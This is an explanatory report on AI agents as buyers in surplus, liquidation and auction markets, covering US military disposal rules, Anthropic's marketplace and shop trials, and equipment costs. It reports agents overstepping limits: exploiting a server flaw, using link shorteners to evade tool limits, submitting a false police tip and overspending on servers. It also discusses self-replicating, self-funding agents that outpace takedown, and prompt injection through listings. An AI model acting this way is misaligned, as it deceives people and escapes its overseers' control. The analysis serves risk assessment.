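# AI Agents as Buyers in Surplus, Liquidation and Auction Markets

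## Surplus, liquidation and auction markets, and what an automated buyer is

A secondary market is a market where owners resell goods. Used trucks, lathes, microscopes and servers sell this way every day, usually for much less than new ones. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task of many steps without instructions for each step. Agents can now shop, which raises the questions of how much physical capacity (vehicles, machine tools, laboratory equipment, computers) an agent could assemble by buying used, and which checks on goods and buyers would still work if many bidders were software.

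Much of the evidence comes from the United States military, which has long sold surplus to the public. *Defense Surplus Equipment Disposal* (Grasso, 2014) traces the military's disposal program to the end of the Second World War, when the government set out to shrink a huge inventory by offering it to civilians.

### Three routes to the buyer

Used equipment reaches buyers mainly through government surplus sales, commercial liquidation and online equipment auctions.

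US government sales depend on a legal distinction between "excess" property, which the agency holding it no longer needs, and "surplus" property, which no part of the federal government needs. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, disposes of unneeded military property through its branch DLA Disposition Services. The stock changes daily and ranges "from air conditioners to vehicles, clothing to computers" (Defense Logistics Agency, *Disposition Services Small Business*, 2026).

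Commercial liquidation turns a company's unwanted stock or equipment into cash. A retailer may sell customer returns by the pallet, and a bankrupt manufacturer may have its whole machine shop sold in a week. Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can sell a company's property outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. The trustee's job is to raise money for the creditors. The buyer must still follow export law, but the process has no general step for asking what the buyer wants the equipment for. Once a good-faith buyer has completed the purchase, a successful appeal ordinarily does not undo the sale unless a court had put it on hold.

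Online auctions are a sales channel shared by liquidators, rental fleets and government agencies, and one machine may be sold by two or three of these kinds of seller in its life. They are also where software can enter most easily, because the listings, prices and bids are already data. Collecting a purchase such as a ten-ton press is harder to automate.

### The order of disposal for US military property

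The public is last in line for military property. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Reutilization, Transfer, and Donation (RTD)* has a 42-day timetable for property in the continental United States. The 42 days start after a short period in which staff inspect and list what has arrived.

| Stage | Days | Who may claim the property |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 1–14 | Military units, and special programs such as those for police and firefighters |
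| Transfer | 15–35 | Other federal agencies |
| Donation | Requests on days 15–35, allocation on days 36–40 | State and local bodies, schools, qualifying nonprofits |
| Final round | 41–42 | Anyone eligible for the earlier stages, first come, first served |
| Public sale | After screening | The general public |

Federal agencies and potential donation recipients see the same listings during the same three weeks, but the agencies have priority, and donation requests are held until the period ends. To take part, a military unit needs its supply officer's approval, and a school or charity must first prove its eligibility to a state agency. An automated buyer with just an account and money could therefore buy the property only at the public sale that follows.

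Much of the equipment never reaches public sale. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the early rounds put 2.35 million items, which had originally cost $2 billion, back into use, and public sales brought in about $84 million, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Farewell to 2025* (2025). These sums don't show what share of the equipment reached the public, because the first is a price when new and the second is what the agency received for used goods.

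The military does not sell everything it has left over. Each type of item carries a DEMIL code, a letter that records whether the military may sell it and what must be done to it first. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Usable Sales*, "usable" surplus must be safe to sell and worth more than its scrap value.

The public buys ordinary usable surplus from a reseller, not from the government. Under two contracts that the Defense Logistics Agency tentatively awarded in 2021, the contract holder pays a percentage of what the goods originally cost. The two contracts cover all surplus approved for public release in the continental United States and three territories, except hazardous material and scrap. The auctioneer Ritchie Bros. won a contract to sell the agency's surplus and resells it on its GovPlanet website. Ann Fandozzi, then the company's chief executive, said in *Ritchie Bros extends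 support of U.S. Department of Defense* that GovPlanet had sold 75,000 of the agency's items in the previous year. When the agency checks its own customer, it is checking the reseller, so someone else has to check the final buyer.

The rules on who may buy are broad. The federal regulation on these sales, eCFR's *§ 273.15 Procedures*, opens them to all persons and organizations, with exceptions:

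- people under 18
- the seller's own staff, officials who work in disposal, and their households
- anyone whom the government has suspended or debarred from its contracts
- anyone who intends to ship the goods to a restricted party
- would-be buyers of munitions or export-controlled goods who do not meet the requirements for an end-use certificate, a form in which buyers state who they are and what they will do with the goods.

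None of the exceptions concerns software that bids on someone's behalf.

### What counts as an automated buyer

An automated buyer is software that finds, chooses and pays for goods without a person approving each purchase. Much shopping software does only part of this. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user whose agent, Muse, compiled a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay but did not buy any. The limit in eBay's user agreement is close to the definition above and applies to bots that place orders "without human review".

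Human review can be cursory, though. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that the tech investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list. His agent had put four cartons in the cart, and Smith had checked out. Because Smith approved the purchase, the agent was not strictly an automated buyer, although in practice nobody decided to buy the eggs.

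*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that agents will trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. It contrasts markets designed for agents and sealed off from the rest of the economy with the default, in which agents join the existing economy. Secondary markets are following the default. The paper also draws a warning from high-speed share trading, where automated traders are thought to have caused the 2010 "flash crash". That warning applies only partly to secondary markets, because the need to collect used equipment slows trade but doesn't slow searching or bidding.

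The legal options for dealing with an automated purchase depend mostly on the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for. There are three cases.

When Anthropic, an AI developer, had its model Claude run a small shop, Claude acted for a named and careful principal. Its instructions warned against excessively large orders, and people at a partner company, Andon Labs, did the restocking and other physical work for an hourly fee. Everyone would have known whom to ask if something had gone wrong.

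The principal, the person an agent acts for, may be careless or malicious. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an operator who, in May 2026, gave an agent access to a cloud account with no spending ceiling or approval step and asked it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, and the bill reached $6,531 in a day. The agent was renting rather than buying, but the same carelessness would cause losses at an auction too. A malicious principal uses an agent to get goods that a seller who knew the facts would refuse to supply.

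An automated buyer can make a purchase that its user did not want. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) opens with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. Luitel argues that Google's payment records can trace what an agent spends but are no help when it buys something the user did not approve.

Existing law already covers careful, careless and malicious principals. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its force because an electronic agent formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. In surplus sales, the Department of Defense (2015) defines a bidder as "any entity" that responds to an offer to sell, and a bid as a response that binds the bidder if the seller accepts it, whether a person or an agent typed it. For controlled goods, the Arms Export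 Control Act covers munitions, and the Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Civil penalties under those regulations do not require proof that the exporter knew of the violation, so a careless principal can be liable. A principal who knowingly has an agent put a false statement on a government form commits the same federal crime as one who writes it by hand.

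This law is a poor fit for purchases that no principal wanted. The account holder may well have to pay, but nobody had the knowledge or intent that most of the criminal offenses require.

### Would an agent buy for itself?

One reason to take unwanted purchases seriously is theoretical. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) both start from an agent that picks whichever actions best advance its goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy, materials and computing power, so agents with very different goals would share a reason to acquire resources, even if no designer gave them that goal. A serious objection is that a resource can be useful without being worth its price. A lathe costs money, needs a building and may attract attention, and an agent whose task is to restock a fridge does that task better without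 one. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) works through the decision theory for agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds a bias towards choices that keep more options open later but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with open-ended goals and long horizons. It is weak for an agent with an errand to run, so the 72 eggs look like a plain mistake.

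By early December 2026, no case had come to light of an AI agent building physical capacity on its own account through surplus, liquidation or auction markets. The closest reports each differ from this in some way. The podcast episode *An AI just bought a robot and a car by itself* describes an experiment, featured in a US news segment in July 2026, in which an agent bought both items with no human confirming each step. The account is second-hand, nothing in it suggests the agent used used-goods markets, and the agent was doing what the experimenters had set it up to do. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an agent that was trying to sell goods, not buy them, in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry. Dent's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (2026) reports an agent that took digital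 test tokens, not equipment.

This absence is only modestly reassuring, because an auction site's records list an account holder, and an outsider could not tell from them whether that person or a program had chosen the lot.

### The scaling test

Most controls in these markets developed around human buyers, who get tired and have other things to do, whereas software can keep trying. Suppose a check wrongly approves 5% of the applications it should refuse, and each application is independent of the last. If nobody notices the pattern, the chance that at least one of fifty bad applications succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A check that is tolerable against people may therefore be close to useless against software, and its error rate alone is not enough to judge it.

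The scaling test puts four questions to every control:

1. Does its cost to the buyer rise with the number of attempts? In a test that Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes, Muse kept renewing 20-minute holds on ten items at a resale site, for hours, without buying any.
2. Does it rely on the buyer's own statements? An end-use certificate does, unless someone checks the answers.
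3. Can one mistaken approval be reused? In EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a Toronto seller's single standing permission let Muse arrange a stranger's visit without the seller's knowledge.
4. Can a mistaken sale be undone? When the military sells unsafe goods on condition that they are mutilated, the government keeps title until its representatives have verified the work, under the eCFR rule.

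The answers often differ between controls on the goods, which depend on what is for sale, and controls on the buyer, which depend on who is buying or what the buyer says. Destroying a sensitive part before the sale does not require trusting anyone's statements, and it works equally well however many bids arrive. But the code for that type of item determines whether the part is destroyed, so a wrong code can release every item of that type.

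## What AI agents can buy today, and where they fail

AI agents can already find cheap goods, agree on a price and close a deal without help. They are worse at judging whether a deal is sensible. In the best-documented trials, people still controlled the money and moved the goods. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic ran with real goods, mainly in its own offices.

### Two trials with real goods

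Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week classified-ads market among 69 employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, at what prices, and how they liked to bargain. Their answers became their agents' instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. A program then picked agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or accept one, and nobody could intervene once trading began. From more than 500 listings, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

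Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once but honored the deals from only one. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead, so the company could measure how much a weaker agent disadvantages its user.

Simon Willison's blog post *Project Vend* covers the first phase of the office shop of that name, mentioned earlier. Under the instructions he quotes, the agent had to make a profit on goods bought from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

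Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results from a second phase. Claudius ran on newer models and had a web browser to compare suppliers, an inventory system that showed what each item had cost, and payment links to collect customers' money before ordering. The company opened more shops in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare, but the business still could not reliably profit on its most popular items.

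| Step | Project Deal | Project Vend, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Agents searched each other's listings | The agent searched suppliers' websites |
| Judge | Agents relied on one short interview | The agent followed a checklist |
| Negotiate | Agents bargained with agents | The agent bargained with people |
| Pay | Anthropic settled up afterwards by gift card | A person checked purchases before the agent could make them |
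| Deliver | Employees met and swapped goods | People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves |

Both trials used models from 2025. Agents have become much more capable since, so the weaknesses in research and pricing have probably shrunk.

### Finding goods and judging them

Agents are best at finding goods. In Project Deal they matched buyers with sellers in ordinary language, without any set format for offers, and Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, was sourcing items reliably by the second phase. Searching for used equipment is more of the same work for software, though tedious for a person, because it means reading far more listings, spread over many sites with different closing times.

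Judging a purchase is harder, partly because an agent often knows little about what its principal already owns. One Project Deal participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already had. The agent had correctly inferred his taste but could not ask whether he needed a second board.

Claudius got better at judging prices when Anthropic made it follow a procedure. In the first phase, it tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices were higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most.

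The same checklist did not catch a legal problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius raised no objection, and neither did Seymour Cash, a second agent that Anthropic had installed as its manager. Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, but canceled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Legal problems like this are more common with surplus equipment than with groceries, since rules not included in the listing may restrict who can own or export an item. A second agent is also a poor safeguard if it runs on the same model as the agent it supervises. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because they ran on the same model.

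Neither trial tested whether an agent can judge the condition of a used machine. The closest case is a ten-year-old folding bicycle in Project Deal. The seller's agent volunteered that it needed some repair, and the buyer's agent used that to bring the price down from $75 to $65. The buyer's agent had only the seller's description to judge from. A lathe can have wear that shows in neither the photographs nor the description, and surplus equipment commonly sells as is, with no warranty. Until somebody tests this, it seems safer to assume that agents buying machinery would buy a fair number of faulty machines.

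### Negotiating a price

Project Deal's comparison of models gives the clearest numbers on bargaining. For the same item, an agent running on Opus paid $2.45 less when buying and got $2.68 more when selling than one running on Haiku. These differences are sizable given the average price of about $20. In one pair of runs, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

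Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to the prices it got, after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. The choice of model mattered much more, but participants hardly noticed it. They rated deals by either model as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A company that buys equipment through a weak agent could therefore overpay for a long time before anyone complained.

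These were friendly negotiations between colleagues' agents, using money that Anthropic provided. In Project Vend, some customers tried to cheat. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the real chief executive. When Anthropic handed a shop over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they also found ways to get free goods.

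Anthropic suspects the cause is that models are trained to be helpful, so they do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, better research tools will not fix the problem. Claudius was mostly selling, but a dishonest seller could exploit the same weakness in a buyer's agent. A timed auction leaves less room for this because the buyer and seller don't have to talk. But the agent still reads the listing, which can contain hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Project Deal did not test for such attacks, and its market was not set up to be adversarial.

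### Paying and taking delivery

Consumer agents in late 2026 can pay, at least for ordinary shopping. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, described in its *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so it can keep working while its user does something else. A dot works through the accounts its user connects.

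In November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the agent never gets the user's card details and every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then gives the shop a payment token in place of the card number. At launch the wallet was open only to US subscribers to the expensive ChatGPT Pro plan who had a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card.

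A person approves each purchase a dot makes this way, so the dot is not an automated buyer. That may change, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The approval step is also a feature of the wallet. If a user instead connects a shopping account with a stored card, whether the agent can spend from it depends on the account's permissions and on whether the site allows agents, which some sites don't. The wallet would be of limited use for heavy equipment, because sellers of expensive machines often want a bank transfer.

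TechSpot notes that Dots compete with Meta's Muse. Muse also acts with its user's permission, but approval at checkout is not enough to keep such an agent within bounds. A fingerprint scan at payment would not have prevented Muse's long holds at the resale site or the stranger's visit in Toronto, because neither involved a payment.

Agents can arrange a delivery more easily than they can carry one out. In Project Deal, two agents arranged a day out with an employee's dog, and the people and the dog met as planned. One agent made up details about moving into a new home, which did no harm there but could cause trouble if a freight company relied on them. An agent still has to find people to do the physical work, either its principal's staff or hired workers.

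### Do agents acquire things nobody asked for?

An agent may acquire something unwanted because it misreads its task or pushes it too far, or, in theory, because it seeks resources for their own sake. A single purchase can look the same in either case, so distinguishing them requires looking at what the agent does before and after. An overzealous agent takes what the task seems to need and stops when the task is over, whereas an agent seeking resources would collect more than the task needs and have a reason to keep the excess afterwards, and perhaps to hide it.

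A Project Deal agent spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself after an employee named Mikaela told it to buy itself something for under $5. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard misjudged what one person wanted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides better evidence, covering agents that crossed a limit on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

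On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website contained no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general.

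The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to the dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

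The case bears directly on controls that rely on a buyer's statements, although it involved no purchase. A model put an invented first-hand account on an official form, which is also what an end-use certificate is, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. This was one run of a small model on an unusual task, and a request to fill in a form as an example encourages made-up answers, so the case can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that an agent can make a false statement when its principal had no dishonest purpose, and that the principal may take months to find out.

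Most of the behavior in Anthropic's report is overzealousness. Anthropic classes it as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. The case involving data behind a fee comes closest to taking a resource, but even there Claude was getting around an obstacle to its task. In a separate assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had taken misaligned actions but "never deviated" from trying to solve their assigned exercises. They did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. The overspending agent that rented five oversized servers was also overzealous, since it rented them for the scan its operator had requested.

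So the known cases point to overzealous agents, not agents that hoard. This evidence is limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models on the cases it had found, and an agent that hid what it had acquired would be less likely to be among them. Short tasks also give an agent little time to accumulate anything. The distinction may not matter much to someone selling equipment, because an agent asked to fit out a workshop as cheaply as possible could buy too much, or misstate what a machine is for, through overzealousness alone.

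### Agents that would earn and spend for themselves

The agents described so far spend somebody else's money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what would change if an agent could pay its own way. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human participation. They expect such agents to emerge by degrees:

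1. A tool-assisted agent carries out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. Cutting these off stops it.
2. A self-funding agent controls its own money and covers its costs. Its host can still shut it down, however much money it has.
3. A replicating agent can pay for new copies of itself elsewhere, so that closing one copy does not end the series.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also changes its own methods and code when conditions change.

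The first three levels would describe most of today's debate about agents and money even without the fourth, because they rest on two loops. In the income loop, the agent earns money and spends it on staying in operation. The condition for this is

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and C_op is the cost of operating over the same period: running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts.

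Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a cheap model whose developer puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. If one agent had both that income and that cost, it would have about $32 a week left before paying for anything else. At that rate, it would need about three years to save $5,000 for a used machine.

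In the replication loop, an agent with money to spare pays for another place to run and starts a copy there, which can earn money and copy itself in turn. The population of copies survives if new ones appear faster than existing ones are shut down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in the paper's notation). A third loop, adaptation, keeps the other two going when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends.

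Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and that there is little evidence agents can earn steadily. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to standard, though that result dates from 2025 and understates current agents. Few tests measure revenue and cost together, so an agent can look successful while losing money. Small errors build up over long tasks, and agents that modify themselves may break things that used to work. Partial examples, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, mostly depend on one kind of income, typically from issuing joke cryptocurrencies.

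The name is slightly misleading, because the agents in the paper pursue goals that a developer has set, such as making money or surviving. Gathering resources would then be the assigned task rather than a goal the agent developed by itself. The paper's main security concern follows from this, since an agent rewarded for revenue may find that illegal work pays better and drift towards it. The paper describes alignment training as a way to reduce this risk but not remove it.

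Qu and colleagues argue that developers would build agents they could not control, because independence from any one platform protects a developer's income and because some people would release such an agent as an experiment. They expect arrangements in which the developer shares the agent's wallet to come first, since these pay the developer. With a shared wallet, a person can still cut off the agent's money. They also argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Their proposals include watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power and giving courts a way to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

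The reply about central control is plausible for software, which can move to another server within minutes, but much less plausible for equipment. A lathe needs a building and a power supply at a fixed address, and it can't be copied along with the agent. If an agent spent its earnings on machinery, it would exchange an asset that is hard to seize for one that a court officer can lock up.

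## What the markets supply and what working capacity costs

Secondary markets sell far more equipment than any one buyer could use, often at a small fraction of its original cost. But the purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of working capacity, because someone still has to move, repair, house, power and run the equipment.

### How much the markets sell

Commercial auctioneers sell much more than the US government does. RB Global, the parent company of Ritchie Bros., sold $16.2 billion of goods in 3.4 million lots in 2025. Just over half of this was cars and other vehicles, including vehicles sold for insurers. Construction machinery and commercial trucks made up about a third.

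Liquidity Services runs GovDeals, where public bodies sell surplus, and other marketplaces for industrial equipment and retail goods. Its sales passed $1.5 billion in the year to September 2025 (Liquidity Services, 2025). Sales for April to June 2026 were $453 million, 10% more than a year earlier (Liquidity Services, 2026).

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods for US federal agencies and sells what they no longer need. OMB's *Sale of Federal Surplus Personal Property* reports that GSA's website, GSA Auctions, sells for most civilian agencies. That document is a program listing from the White House budget office and has no sales figure later than 2017. Fernandez's *GSA*, an archived article from the agency's website, reports that one of GSA's busiest regional offices disposed of more than 35,000 items in four years and took in $253 million. Fernandez's *Selling Personal Property*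 (2021) mentions a forklift, a pickup truck, a laboratory centrifuge and a 500-kilowatt diesel generator, all on sale at the same time.

| Seller | Period | Sales | Average per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB Global: cars and other vehicles | 2025 | $8.7 billion | $3,500 |
| RB Global: construction and commercial transport | 2025 | $5.7 billion | $15,100 |
| RB Global: everything else | 2025 | $1.9 billion | $3,300 |
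| Liquidity Services | Year to September 2025 | Over $1.5 billion | $1,500 (October–December 2025) |
| GSA: one regional office | Four years | $253 million | $7,200 |
| US military | Year to September 2025 | $84 million | Not published |

The averages are only a rough guide to prices, because a lot can be anything from a single excavator to a pallet of small tools. RB Global's figures also don't separate machine tools or laboratory equipment from other goods.

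The military's $84 million is less than the public paid, because it leaves out the reseller's markup. GovPlanet belongs to RB Global, so adding the rows would count some military surplus twice.

Military surplus is also a shrinking source for the public. Sales returned $104 million to the US Treasury in fiscal 2014, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Materiel Disposition* (2015), so revenue had fallen by about a fifth by 2025, before allowing for inflation. The Defense Logistics Agency now wants to keep more for official use. Joy (2024), in *2024 Highlights*, reports that its disposal director set a goal of tripling the number of items reused. In 2025 it also began testing ways to recover scarce materials from unwanted property, such as boron carbide from body armor plates.

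The same review puts the original cost of all the property the agency processed in fiscal 2025 at $232 billion. If that figure is right, the $2 billion of property that went back into official use was less than 1% of the total. The review doesn't break down the rest by sale, scrap and destruction.

### How far prices fall

The clearest price comparisons are old and come from *DOD Excess Property* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO followed the military's liquidation sales from November 2005 to June 2006 and recorded the goods' original cost and sale price.

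| Goods | Original cost | Sale price | Share of original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 frequency counters | $25,275 | $5,506 | 22% |
| 20 gasoline engines | $62,380 | $6,221 | 10% |
| 40 field X-ray processing enclosures | $289,400 | $2,914 | 1% |

GAO was looking for new, unused goods that the military still needed, so wear does not explain these discounts. The engines sold for an average of $311 each in March 2006. That June, the Marine Corps ordered four identical engines from the military's own stores and paid $3,119 for each. The X-ray enclosures sold for about $73 each while the supply depot had none in stock.

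GAO chose its cases to show waste, so they probably exaggerate the usual discount. GSA's *Agency Annual Reports* give a broader measure. They cover "exchange/sale" transactions, in which an agency trades in or sells equipment it is replacing. From 2005 to 2008, agencies recovered 22% to 29% of the original cost each year. Over the four years, goods that had cost about $6.5 billion brought in $1.6 billion, or 25%. These figures include trade-in allowances as well as cash.

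Newer figures of this kind may be hard to get because text that GSA (2025) published in the Federal Register in December 2025 removes the requirement for agencies to report these transactions.

Most recent auction results give the sale price but not the original cost, so the discount can't be calculated. In *GovDeals Wrapped*, Liquidity Services' review of 2025 sales, one lot of surplus office phones drew 37 bids and sold for nearly $700, which is evidence of demand for ordinary goods.

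### Why discounts vary

Part of the variation comes from measuring prices against acquisition cost. The Department of Defense defines this as the amount paid for the property, including transport and less any discounts. The figure does not account for age, inflation or a fall in the price of newer models. A lathe that sells for 40% of its acquisition cost may therefore be a better bargain than a computer that sells for 5%.

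Sellers also differ in how much they gain from a good price. An agency that uses the exchange/sale route can put the money towards a replacement, so it has a reason to hold out for a higher bid. The military's disposal branch has less reason to. Its 90 field offices and 1,500 staff cost $405 million, according to the 2015 rule, almost four times what sales returned to the Treasury in fiscal 2014. Most of that cost is unrelated to selling, but storing unwanted goods is expensive, and the rule allows property to be abandoned or destroyed when keeping it would cost more than a sale would raise. Such a seller can benefit from accepting a low bid because it frees storage space.

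Military staff combine cheap items into batch lots to save time on handling and paperwork. One batch lot in GAO's report held 591 electronic items with an original cost of $112,700 and sold for about $58. A bidder who wanted only a few of those items had to buy, sort and store all 591.

Buyers also pay less when they can't tell whether something works. A timing unit that had cost the military $343,695 sold for $65. The listing described it as unserviceable but repairable, although it seemed to GAO to be in working order.

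Specialized goods attract few bidders. A lot of 40 X-ray processing enclosures has far fewer potential buyers than a gasoline engine. Competition can be thin even on a large site. Liquidity Services' *LQDT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* reports 983,000 auction participants and 264,000 completed transactions for the last quarter of 2025, or fewer than four participants per transaction. Liquidity Services reported sales of $398 million for that quarter, an average of about $1,500 per transaction.

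An automated buyer's speed at searching would help most with badly described lots. The advantage would probably shrink as more buyers used such software, because they would find the same lots and bid against one another. A large number of agents could not all count on buying at one cent or ten cents on the dollar.

### From equipment to working capacity

Equipment becomes capacity when it can do a job reliably. The total cost over n years is roughly:

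Total cost = P + T + R + n × (S + E + L + M)

P is the purchase price including auction fees, T is transport and installation, and R is initial repairs. The buyer pays these once. S is the site, E is electricity, L is labor, and M is spare parts and other supplies such as cutting tools. These costs recur every year.

The example below is a small US workshop with a lathe, a milling machine, a drill press, a bandsaw and a welder, all bought used, and one full-time machinist. The fee rate comes from RB Global's 2025 results, in which revenue from buyers was about 14% of the value of the goods it sold. The assumed machine price is between the company's averages for miscellaneous lots ($3,300) and for construction and transport lots ($15,100). The other figures are round-number assumptions and would vary widely by location.

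| Cost | First year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Five machines at $5,000 | $25,000 | Assumption |
| Auction fees at 14% | $3,500 | RB Global's 2025 results |
| Transport and installation at $1,500 per machine | $7,500 | Assumption |
| Repair at 20% of the machine price | $5,000 | Assumption |
| Site: 2,000 square feet at $12 a year | $24,000 | Assumption |
| Electricity: 20,000 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents | $3,000 | Assumption |
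| Labor: 2,000 hours at $35 | $70,000 | Assumption |
| Spare parts and cutting tools | $4,000 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$142,000** | |

The purchase price, including fees, is $28,500, or 20% of the first year's cost. Labor is almost half of that year's cost. Excluding the purchase price, the workshop costs $113,500 in its first year.

The 20% depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If the machines cost twice as much, and repairs rise in proportion, the share is 32%.
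- If the owner does the machining unpaid, it is 40%.
- Over two years instead of one, it is 12%.

An agent that is very good at finding bargains would therefore not change the economics much. Halving the purchase price would save $14,250, or 10% of the first year's cost.

The running costs are also a serious obstacle for an agent that has to fund itself. This workshop needs $41,000 to open and about $1,900 a week to run. In the example based on Qu and colleagues' figures, $32 a week is left over, so saving the $41,000 would take almost 25 years.

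A principal who already has a building and staff with time to spare would pay only for the machines, transport, repair, electricity and parts. These come to $48,000 in the first year, and the purchase price is 59% of that, so cheap used equipment matters most to people and organizations that already have some of what they need.

The example also leaves out some problems that are hard to price. Larger machines often need three-phase power, which a small rented unit may not have. A used machine may arrive without its manual, software or tool holders. If its maker has stopped producing parts, one broken component can put it out of use for months. Five machines bought at five auctions may also not suit one another. For example, the milling machine may not be able to hold the parts that the lathe produces.

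### Would buying new do just as well?

Almost everything in secondary markets is also available new, so how much these markets add depends on price, waiting time, the checks that manufacturers make and the records that a sale leaves.

If used machines sell for a quarter of their original cost, in line with GSA's figures, the five machines in the example would cost $100,000 new. Without auction fees or initial repairs, the first year with new machines would cost $208,500. Buying used saves 32% of that, much less than the 75% discount on the machines. For the principal who already has a building and staff, it saves 58%. So the objection is fairly strong for someone starting from nothing and weaker for someone expanding an existing workshop.

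**Waiting time.** A used machine already exists, so a buyer can have it as soon as they have paid and arranged transport. Manufacturers and dealers keep common models in stock, but a large or unusual machine may take months to build. Joy describes how Maui's wastewater authority had a critical equipment failure in 2024 and the Defense Logistics Agency donated a working centrifuge from the Navy at Pearl Harbor, which saved local taxpayers $600,000. The centrifuge was donated to a public body, not sold on the market, but a buyer gets the same advantage from having a machine nearby.

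The disadvantage is that buyers can't order a used machine and have to wait for one to come up for sale. A buyer who needs one particular model may wait longer for it to appear at auction than a factory would take to make it, but a buyer who would accept any of ten models will rarely wait long.

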